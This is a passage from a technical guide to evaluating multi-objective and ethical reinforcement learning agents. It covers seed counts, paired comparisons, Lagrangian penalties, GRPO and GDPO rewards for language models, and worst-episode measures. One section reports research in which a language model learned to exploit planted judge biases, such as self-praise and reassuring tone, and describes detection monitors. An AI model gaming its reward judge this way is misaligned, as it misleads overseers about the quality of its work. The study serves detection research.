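so at 95 per cent confidence the five clean runs rule out only shares above 45 per cent. Ten clean runs lower the bound to 26 per cent, 20 to 14 per cent and 59 to just under 5 per cent. Corazza and colleagues use a related method, the Wilson interval, for the share of seeds that succeed. For 50 seeds without a single success it runs from 0 to 7.1 per cent, where a bootstrap interval would have no width at all.

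Running this many seeds is hard with large language models because each seed requires another expensive training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters and found that changing the seed affected the results more than any change it tested to the data or the recipe. It estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

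The same experiment shows why some components may need more seeds than others. Across three seeds, the model always reasoned in the intended language, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a similar contrast between tasks. Over five seeds, the variance of a model's accuracy was 0.07 on one language task and 18.22 on another, or standard deviations of about 0.3 and 4.3 points.

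*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tested coding agents that try to improve a small language model in several subjects. For one agent, the standard deviation over three seeds was 5.6 points in mathematics and 1.0 in medicine. But three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, a 95 per cent interval for the true value extends from about half the estimate to six times it. An evaluator should choose the number of seeds based on the component that varies most relative to the difference that matters, which for the courier is probably bumps.

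### Using the same seeds for both methods

An evaluator can often get more from a fixed number of runs by training both methods on the same seeds. If seed 7 produces an unusually crowded town, both couriers face the crowds, and the difference between them depends less on how crowded the town was. For $n$ pairs, the average difference has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n},$$

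where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two methods and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same seed. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9, pairing reduces the variance to a tenth.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a government policy to set taxes in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. When the reward covered both output and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1. The 95 per cent interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when runs were paired by seed. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

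The benefit of pairing can differ between components. When the simulated government was rewarded only for economic output, the correlation between the two versions was 0.917 for output and 0.681 for wealth inequality. If the two versions had equal standard deviations, pairing would reduce the variance of their difference by a factor of about 12 for output and 3 for inequality.

High correlations between runs that share a seed aren't guaranteed. Sharma's two versions differed by a single policy instrument, and he suggests that a given seed usually led both to the same broad economic regime. Two very different algorithms may use their random numbers in a different order, and their runs may soon share nothing but the seed. The correlation is then near zero, and pairing doesn't improve the estimate. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise. A pilot can show whether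 pairing helps. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests running about ten paired seeds, calculating the standard deviation of the differences, and using it to determine how many pairs the experiment needs.

### Several components, several tests

An evaluator who tests each component separately has more chances of a false alarm. If two methods are really identical and the evaluator runs four independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

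$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.185,$$

or 18.5 per cent. The components usually depend on each other, which changes this figure, but it can't exceed 20 per cent, the sum of the four separate risks.

The *Bonferroni correction*, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the four p-values has to be at most 1.25 per cent. It works whether or not the tests are independent. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5/4 per cent, the next with 5/3, then 5/2 and finally 5, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 1.0, 1.5, 3.0 and 20 per cent, only the first difference is significant under Bonferroni, but the first two are under Holm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies Holm's method within seven groups that contain 290 tests in all. If no real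 differences existed, about 14 or 15 of those tests would give false alarms without a correction.

The firm needs to correct for multiple tests if it claims that its new method is better on at least one of four components, but not if it claims that the method is better on all four, because then every test has to succeed and one lucky result is not enough. The correction also makes a real increase in bumps harder to detect. If missing such an increase would be worse than a false alarm, the evaluator can decide before the experiment to test the pedestrian component at the full 5 per cent level and correct only the rest.

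Agarwal and colleagues prefer not to use significance tests, partly because readers often take a non-significant result as proof of no difference. A confidence interval for the change in bumps makes that mistake less likely. If the interval runs from −0.5 to 3, the increase is not statistically significant, but the new method may still hit as many as three more people per round.

### Meeting every objective in the same run

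Component averages and separate tests don't show whether the same run does well on every component. Suppose the firm wants at least 25 parcels and at most one bump per round. In the example where half the runs resemble courier B and half resemble courier A, half meet the delivery target and half meet the pedestrian limit, but none meets both. If 80 per cent of runs meet each of four objectives, the share that meets all four can be anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and would be 41 per cent if the objectives were independent. The evaluator therefore has to set the limits beforehand, check each run against all of them and count the runs that pass.

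Ding and colleagues used a measure of this kind when they counted the runs that ended in the best policy. The standard algorithm did so in one of 20 runs, although 18 of the 20 met the safety limit. MOSS did so in 15 of 20, or 75 per cent, with a Wilson interval of 53 to 89 per cent.

These intervals are wide because a pass or a fail carries less information than a score. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared agents with and without memory in a simulated grid world and calculated how many paired seeds its measures would need. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of seeds that learn the task would take 93 pairs, and detecting a difference of 5 points would take 369. The paper also warns that more seeds can't replace more test maps. Training more seeds on one map gives a more precise estimate of how the method performs on that map, but doesn't show how it performs on others.

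## Reading the component curves

Most component curves have shapes that can be explained in more than one way, and the obvious explanation is often wrong. To choose between explanations, an evaluator usually needs one more number, such as a different agent's result or a count not shown in the plot.

### Reference lines

Suppose a trained courier delivers 25 parcels and bumps three people per round. Whether that is a good result depends on what other robots do in the same town, so the evaluator should draw at least three of them as horizontal lines on each component's plot:

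| Reference | Parcels | Bumps |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that acts at random | 1 | 2 |
| Robot trained on deliveries alone | 36 | 8 |
| Full compliance | 20 | 0 |

The courier bumps three people instead of the eight bumped by the robot trained on deliveries alone, but it delivers 11 fewer parcels. The random robot bumps fewer people than the trained courier, but only because it hardly leaves the depot. Without the random robot's line, a reader might mistake two bumps per round for good performance.

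Full compliance doesn't always mean a value of zero, since distracted pedestrians may walk into even the most careful courier. The evaluator then has to measure the full-compliance level by running a hand-written cautious policy. Where the rules set a limit, the reference line goes at that limit. *CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its cost per episode stays below 25, and runs PPO without any constraint to estimate how much reward an agent can earn when it ignores safety. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), an older benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, divides each agent's reward by that of unconstrained PPO and each agent's cost by the limit. Both reference lines are therefore at 1, and a cost above 1 is a breach.

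### The civility game's curves

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published component curves for a task small enough to have exact reference lines. In their civility game, the learning agent can move forward, left or right, or push the garbage in any of those directions. The other agent walks a fixed route, except that it has a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the first step. They gave the ethical rewards a weight of 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.7, and trained the agent for 5,000 iterations with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. One curve shows the individual return, and the other shows the ethical return, which combines penalties and bonuses. The individual return settles at 0.59 and the ethical return at 2.4, both after fewer than 1,500 episodes.

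Those two numbers identify the policy, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had already calculated what each candidate would earn:

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 1.2 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 |

An agent that reaches an ethical return of 2.4 has incurred no penalties, because 2.4 is the highest possible value and any penalty would lower it. A return of 1.2 would be ambiguous, since the agent might use the bin in half of its episodes, or use it every time but occasionally hit its neighbour with the garbage.

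The individual curve is easier to misread. It seems to show that civility costs the agent seven eighths of its performance, from 4.67 down to 0.59. But these are discounted values, with a discount factor of 0.7. The agent loses 1 point at each step before it arrives and gains 20 on arrival, so 0.59 fits an arrival at the sixth action:

$$-(1 + 0.7 + 0.7^2 + 0.7^3 + 0.7^4) + 20 \times 0.7^5 \approx 0.59.$$

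By the same calculation, a discounted return of 4.67 is consistent with arriving at the fourth action. Without discounting, the two returns are 15 and 17. The civil agent gets to work two steps later than the other agent.

The curves show that Q-learning can find the ethical policy at this weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues don't state how many times they ran the experiment, and the plot has no band for variation between seeds, so readers can't tell how often training succeeds. They also plot only one weight. A second run at 0.69, which should end at the regimented policy's values, would have shown that the weight made the difference. It is also unclear what they plotted, since they describe it as the agent's value vector in the text but as the rewards accumulated per episode in the caption. An agent that still takes random actions would often fall short of 2.4 in individual episodes.

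The reference lines have to be in the same units as the curves. In the 2022 version by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the table gives the ethical policy a return of 0.24, but the learning curve ends at 2.4, ten times the return for full compliance, apparently because the scales were mixed up.

### A rising total and a falling ethical component

Suppose the courier's total return rises throughout training while its pedestrian return falls from 0 to −5. The weight on bumps may be too low, as most readers would conclude, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find a better policy that the reward already favours.

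The evaluator can tell these explanations apart by comparing the trained robot's total reward with that of a compliant robot under the same weight. The trained robot delivers 30 parcels and bumps five people, and courier A delivers 20 and bumps nobody. At a weight of 1, the trained robot scores 25 and courier A scores 20, so the designer has to change the weight because the robot that hits people earns more reward. At a weight of 3, the trained robot scores only 15. Courier A already earns more, so the remedy is longer training or better exploration. If no compliant robot exists yet, the evaluator can write a simple policy by hand or train one with a much larger weight.

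Exposure can also explain the fall. An untrained courier may pass ten people per round and bump one of them, while the trained courier passes 200 and bumps five. Bumps rise fivefold, but the share of encounters that end in a bump drops from 10 to 2.5 per cent. To calculate this share, the evaluator has to log encounters, for instance by counting the people who come within two metres of the robot. The share measures how skilfully the robot drives, but the increase in bumps still matters because five people per round get hit.

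### Task first, ethics later

In many plots the task component improves first and the ethical component follows much later. The reason may again be exposure to the relevant situations, since a courier can't learn to drive around people until it has learned to leave the depot. In constrained training, the delay may come from the algorithm that sets the penalty. The delay alone therefore doesn't show that the agent found the ethical objective harder.

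Many constrained methods use a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, a weight on the cost that the program adjusts during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when the policy is safely below it. A simple version of the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - d)\big),$$

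where $c$ is the measured cost, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is one bump per round, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. As long as the courier bumps at most one person per round, it pays no penalty at all. If its bumps then jump to five, $\lambda$ grows by 0.4 per update and takes five updates to reach 2, the weight at which careful courier A and careless courier B have equal totals. Only after that does the reward favour careful driving. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this violation-triggered activation, and adds that the penalty can lag further behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

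The evaluator should plot the penalty weight $\lambda$ below the component curves and train the agent again with $\lambda$ fixed from the start. If the pedestrian curve improves early in the second run, the penalty's timing caused the delay. If it still improves late, the cause is more likely limited exposure to pedestrians or the difficulty of the task itself.

### A perfect score from doing nothing

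A pedestrian return of zero could come from a robot that drives carefully or from one that never leaves the depot. The delivery curve distinguishes them if the plot includes the random robot's line, because a robot that delivers no more than the random one hasn't shown that it drives carefully. A count of encounters with pedestrians gives the same information more directly.

An entire class of methods can do well on safety but poorly on the task. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark that covers several types of robot, finds that methods with a Lagrange multiplier are generally the best at safety. But they struggle to learn the task with robot arms, where another class of methods does well on both. Someone who read only the safety results would choose the wrong method for an arm.

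An agent can also look harmless because its episodes end early. A courier that tips over after 30 steps has had little time to hit anyone. Dividing violations by steps helps, but it treats one long violation and several brief ones alike. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) illustrates this with two paths with similar total costs. One path stays in the forbidden zone for eight consecutive steps, while the other never stays for more than three.

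One measure of safety violations divides the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. The reported score is the highest value in each batch of training episodes, averaged over batches. A ten-step violation in a 50-step episode scores 0.2, while a six-step violation in a 12-step episode scores 0.5, so a violation no longer looks small just because the episode was short. But an episode that ends before the first violation still scores zero, so the evaluator needs to plot episode length as well.

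### A flat curve and a limit that never binds

A safe-learning method may not be the reason a robot stays within its safety limit. Suppose the limit is one bump per round, and a courier robot trained with the method bumps 0.5 people per round from start to finish. In a quiet town, a courier trained only to deliver might also bump 0.5 people per round, in which case the safety method would have made no difference.

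If an agent trained without the ethical component also keeps its violations within the limit, the constraint does not bind, and the experiment can't show that the method works. A multiplier that never leaves zero also suggests that the constraint does not bind, because the algorithm never applied a penalty. The evaluator can then tighten the limit or move the test to a busier street. *CRAX* makes its cost limit adjustable for this kind of purpose and provides each task at three levels of difficulty.

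A flat curve may also come from a faulty detector, which a few staged bumps would expose.

### Components that swing

Sometimes deliveries and bumps rise together, fall together and rise again. When training uses a Lagrange multiplier, the rule that adjusts the penalty often causes this pattern, though a reader may attribute it to noise or to an unsuitable learning algorithm.

A simplified model explains why. Let $x$ be the number of bumps above the limit, and let $\lambda^*$ be the penalty at which the policy stops changing. The penalty grows in proportion to the excess, and bumps decline in proportion to the amount by which the penalty exceeds $\lambda^*$:

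$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \alpha x, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -k(\lambda - \lambda^*).$$

Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -\alpha k\, x,$$

which is the equation of a weight bouncing on a spring. When bumps come down to the limit, the penalty is at its peak, so the robot goes on becoming more cautious and delivers less. The penalty then drains away, and the bumps return.

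Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed such swings in a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200. The penalty and the cost were a quarter of a cycle apart, as the model predicts. They then made the penalty respond to the current size of the violation and its trend, as well as to the accumulated excess. In their experiment, this damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations. In the simplified model, responding to the current violation adds the term $-k\beta\, dx/dt$ to the last equation, where $\beta$ is the strength of the response, and this term acts like friction. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce oscillation and finds that the earlier rules have the form of special cases of its own.

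To find the cause of the swings, the evaluator can plot the penalty with the cost and look for the quarter-cycle delay, then freeze the penalty and see whether the swings stop. With fixed weights, the components can swing because two policies earn nearly the same total reward. At a weight of 2, for example, a courier can drift between A's behaviour and B's without changing its total. If the total stays level while both components swing, that suggests the reward hardly distinguishes the policies.

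### Two rewards in language-model training

The reward for a language model is often the sum of a score for correct answers and a score for something easier, such as using the right format. In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens to the separate rewards when a widely used algorithm trains on the sum.

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's total reward $R_j$ with the others:

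$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The result $A_j$, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages that answer. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4142, but the advantages are the same, so training encourages an answer that satisfies both objectives no more than an answer that satisfies one.

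Liu and colleagues' alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.7071, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.4142. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the scale steady. Contrary to Liu and colleagues' claim, GDPO with equal weights can't separate three answers with equal totals when the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), because the two sets of normalised rewards are opposites and add up to zero.

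They first trained small models to call external tools, such as software functions. One reward, 0 or 1, was for the required format, and the other, from −3 to 3, was for the correct call. They trained for 100 steps, repeated each experiment five times and tested the models on a public benchmark. They also tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which gives different advantages for totals of 1 and 2. The average results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters were:

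| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

During training, the variant without the division earned about as much correctness reward as GDPO, but its format reward never improved. The untrained model's format was correct 4.74 per cent of the time, and training made it worse. One possible reason is that the correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one. On the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, GRPO reached 39.20 per cent accuracy and 81.64 per cent correct format, while GDPO reached 40.87 and 82.23 per cent. The gap in format is small, and the averages have no measure of spread.

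The second experiment used competition mathematics. Models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate reward of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. Under both algorithms, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

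The length reward stayed close to perfect under both methods, so its curve gave almost no warning of trouble. But Liu and colleagues had also recorded the longest response in each batch, which rose sharply under GRPO after about 400 steps and kept falling under GDPO. They mention no repeated runs for these curves, so the timing of the decline may be peculiar to one run. The final scores for this model show accuracy, followed by the share of responses that exceeded the length limit:

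| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3% / 35.0% | 83.6% / 1.5% | 86.2% / 0.8% |
| AIME | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| AMC | 62.0% / 67.5% | 64.5% / 3.2% | 69.0% / 2.3% |
| Minerva | 38.4% / 51.4% | 43.5% / 1.7% | 44.0% / 0.3% |
| Olympiad | 44.1% / 70.1% | 44.3% / 2.6% | 46.6% / 1.9% |

On AIME, the hardest of these tests for the model, GDPO is 6.3 points more accurate than GRPO but only returns the model to roughly its accuracy before training. Two larger models were less accurate on AIME after training with either method. One fell from 55.4 per cent to 50.2 with GRPO and 53.1 with GDPO, and the other fell from 63.7 per cent to 54.6 with GRPO and 56.9 with GDPO. Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is true for length in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but GRPO is slightly more accurate in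 four of them.

Lowering the weight on the length reward was an imprecise way to protect correctness. On a 7-billion-parameter model, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong responses, which clearly increased only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4, while overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. It also changes what the length curve measures. Because a short wrong answer now gets no length reward, the curve cannot exceed the share of correct answers, and the evaluator has to record actual length separately.

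Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with rewards for passing tests, for length and for running without errors. Pass rates under the two methods differed by at most 0.7 points on four benchmarks. GDPO's programs produced errors less often on all four (18.8 against 20.3 per cent on one, 2.5 against 3.9 on another), and fewer of its responses were too long. GDPO's benefit here was almost entirely in the secondary components.

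### Components that the agent exploits

A component may rise only because the agent has learned to exploit how that component is measured, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The risk is high when another language model assigns the score using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. If that model gives higher scores to confident answers, the agent may learn to praise its own answers.

Normally nobody knows which part of a judge's score is undeserved. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the flaw themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer by the rubric and a second judge looks for a single irrelevant feature. The training reward is

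$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing or reassurance, and self-praise. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, with one planted bias per run.

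The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. In those runs, the training reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation using the average gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They smoothed both measures over five steps and took the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. Their lowest threshold for the gap, 0.08, means that 16 per cent of answers received the bonus. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent starting step as their estimate and the full range as a measure of uncertainty.

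They then tested the trained models on other questions. The VerInstruct models took IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, and the HealthBench models took a test from the same benchmark as their training tasks:

| Training tasks | Planted bias | Exploitation starts at step (range) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
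| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three VerInstruct models with a planted bias ended up worse at following instructions than the starting model, although their training reward rose.

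The model tended to find a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it, so an evaluator who stopped at step 400 would have missed the bias in both judges that favoured self-praise. The range for format is wide because exploitation grew slowly. Even when Wang and colleagues asked the model directly for that format, it produced it in only 66 per cent of attempts, compared with 95 per cent or more for the other features.

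An independent measure helps only if it doesn't share the judge's weakness. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the learned habits also raise scores from Arena-Hard's judge.

These results come mainly from one small model, and the rubric score used as the clean reference is itself assigned by a language model. In ordinary training, an evaluator lacks even that reference and has to look for exploitation in the answers. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that is given only the tasks, rubrics, answers and training rewards. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed and then searches for the step at which the change began. The better of two versions missed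 the six starting points by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in the slow format run. A simpler monitor that judged 16 checkpoints one at a time, using a few answers from each, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

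## When the average hides the worst episodes

Each point on a component curve is a mean over evaluation episodes, and a mean can hide the worst of them. Suppose couriers E and F both deliver 20 parcels per round. Courier E bumps one person in every second round. Courier F bumps nobody in 19 rounds out of 20 and ten people in the other. Both average 0.5 bumps per round, so their component curves are identical.

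### The worst tenth of episodes

The *worst-decile mean* tells the two robots apart. The evaluator sorts the $N$ episodes from most violations to fewest, so that $V_{(1)}$ is the highest count, and averages the first tenth:

$$\text{CVaR}_{10\%} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} V_{(i)}, \qquad K = \lceil 0.1N \rceil.$$

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance. In 100 typical rounds, the worst decile contains $K = 10$ rounds. Courier E's ten worst rounds have one bump each, so its worst-decile mean is 1. Courier F has ten bumps in five of its ten worst rounds and none in the other five, so its mean is 5.

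| Measure | Courier E | Courier F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bumps per round | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of rounds with a bump | 50% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Worst-decile mean | 1 | 5 |

Courier F looks ten times safer when judged by the share of rounds with a bump, so an evaluator who reports only that share may choose F despite its disastrous rounds.

The worst-decile mean is also an average, so it can understate very rare events. If a robot bumps ten people in one round out of 1,000 and nobody in the rest, its worst-decile mean is only 0.1, while the mean of its worst hundredth is 1. The evaluator also needs to run enough episodes to catch the bad ones. With 20 test rounds, the chance of missing all of courier F's bad rounds is 36 per cent, and with 100 rounds it is 0.6 per cent.

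### Applying a budget before or after averaging

Suppose the firm allows one bump per round and regards a round with more as worthless. For a round with $P$ parcels and $B$ bumps, its utility function is

$$u(P, B) = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } B \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } B > 1. \end{cases}$$

The evaluator can apply this rule to the average round (SER) or to each round separately (ESR). With $\mathbf{G}$ for the vector of component returns in one episode, the two values are

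$$V_{\text{SER}} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad V_{\text{ESR}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

Couriers E and F both average 20 parcels and 0.5 bumps per round, so both have an SER value of 20. Courier E never exceeds the bump budget, so its ESR value is also 20. Courier F exceeds it in one round in 20, which makes that round worthless, so its ESR value is 19. A robot that bumps two people in every other round averages exactly one bump per round, so its SER value is still 20, but half of its rounds are worthless and its ESR value is 10.

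ESR isn't always stricter than SER. If a robot delivers 20 parcels per round and bumps ten people in one round out of five, it averages two bumps per round, so its SER value is 0. Its ESR value is 16, because the other four rounds are clean. A robot that bumps two people in every round bumps just as many people overall but has an ESR value of 0. Under this utility function, a robot that has already bumped two people in a round loses nothing by bumping eight more, so the designer should also subtract a penalty for each bump.

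Hayes and colleagues choose between the criteria by asking how people will use the policy. SER suits a commuter with a flexible employer, who can make up for a late arrival by being early on other days. If the employer fines every late arrival, ESR is appropriate because each journey has to succeed on its own. ESR also suits a patient who can choose a treatment only once.

### Different episodes, same averages

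No weighted sum would select courier D, which delivers 26 parcels and bumps four people per round. Suppose the firm tosses a coin before each round and sends either courier A (20 parcels, no bumps) or courier C (36 parcels, eight bumps). On average this mixture delivers 28 parcels and bumps four people, so it dominates courier D on a plot of means. But the mixture bumps eight people in half of its rounds, while courier D never bumps more than four.

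A plot of means can't show this difference because a mean return depends only on how often the agent does each thing in total. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ during an episode. Researchers call this the *occupancy measure*. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) writes the expected return of each reward function as

$$J_j(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r_j(s,a).$$

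The formula doesn't include how the visits are spread over episodes, so ten bumps in one episode contribute the same amount as one bump in each of ten episodes.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that in a finite process, the mean vectors of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on its Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of the components. An agent trained on a per-episode budget therefore can't get beyond the front that weighted sums can reach. If it appears to, the agents trained on weighted sums were probably not trained well enough.

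This result also holds when the agent uses information about the past. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, recall a known theorem for discounted processes and those whose expected duration has a fixed limit. It states that for every policy there is a *stationary* one, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, with the same occupancy measure. Suppose a courier counts its bumps and drives more cautiously after the first. Some other policy keeps no count but has the same average deliveries and bumps, so the evaluator has to look at separate rounds to find out whether the counting helps.

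### The Craftax experiment

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested this in Craftax, a fast survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores randomly generated levels. Their paper is still under review. They defined three dilemmas, in each of which they expected the unethical action to earn extra game reward:

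- In No Killing, a violation is killing a harmless creature, such as a cow, for food. The agent can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, the agent may harvest eight units of wood per episode, and every further unit is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, a violation is killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

They compared four training methods. One subtracts 10 points from the game reward for each violation. It has three versions, one of which also ends the episode after the first violation and another after the fourth. A second method keeps the penalty as a separate component and multiplies it by one of five weights from 0.1 to 10. They call this method SER, although SER and ESR are equivalent for a weighted sum. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations below a limit of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 per episode.

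The remaining method trains on the utility of each episode. For an episode with game return $R$ and $v$ violations, the utility is

$$u(R, v) = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - c\,v,$$

where $k$ is the number of violations allowed, $c$ is a charge for each violation and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. With a budget of one violation, a charge of 1 and a return of 34, the utility is 34 for a clean episode, 32.9 with one violation and −1.9 with two.

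At each time step, the agent's reward is the change in this utility since the previous step. These changes add up to the utility of the whole episode because the intermediate values cancel, as in the breakable-bottles task. An agent that has earned 20 points and kills its second creature immediately loses about 21 points. Because the value of an action depends on how much of the budget remains, the agent also receives its accumulated component returns as input.

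Singh and colleagues trained 183 agents for a billion steps each, with three seeds per setting. They tested each agent in 64 copies of the game for 4,096 steps per copy, which gave about 2,400 completed episodes for each method and setting. During these tests a detector counted violations but gave no reward and never ended an episode, so no agent could look good because a violation cut its episodes short.

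The detector compares the creatures alive before and after each step, so it counts two kills in one step as two. It misses a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's place in memory during the same step. Craftax's own achievement flags record only the first kill of each type in an episode, so a count based on them would nearly always be 0 or 1. A 0-or-1 count with mean $m$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, so the spread would add no information beyond the mean.

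An agent that kills more also tends to earn more, so a heavier tail may only mean that the designer chose a laxer setting. Singh and colleagues therefore paired each ESR agent with the SER agent and the Lagrangian agent whose mean returns were closest to its own in the same dilemma. This comparison, which they call *matched return*, leaves out the agents trained with a fixed penalty.

### Results for No Killing

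Without any ethical component, the agents averaged a return of 37.05 and killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of episodes. Agents with almost no violations averaged 30.9 to 31.9, whichever method trained them. The budget-trained agents lay on the same front of mean return against mean violations as the others, as the theory predicts. Their worst episodes differed:

| Method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one violation | Worst-decile mean |
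|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 ± 0.07 |
| Lagrangian, limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 ± 0.03 |
| SER, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 ± 0.20 |

The last two columns are consistent. None of the ESR agent's episodes had more than two kills, so its worst tenth consists of the 0.4 per cent with two kills and 9.6 per cent with one, which gives a mean of (0.4 × 2 + 9.6 × 1)/10 = 1.04. For the SER agent, 12.1 per cent of episodes had two kills and 1.7 per cent had three or more. Counting three or more as exactly three gives a mean of 2.17 for the worst tenth, slightly below the reported figure.

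Allowing more kills didn't raise the return. With budgets of one, two and four kills, the ESR agents had average returns of 34.15, 34.00 and 33.24, and their worst-decile means rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. An agent that may kill four creatures could behave like the one that may kill one, so the drop in return must come from imperfect training or chance differences between seeds.

### How far the objective explains the difference

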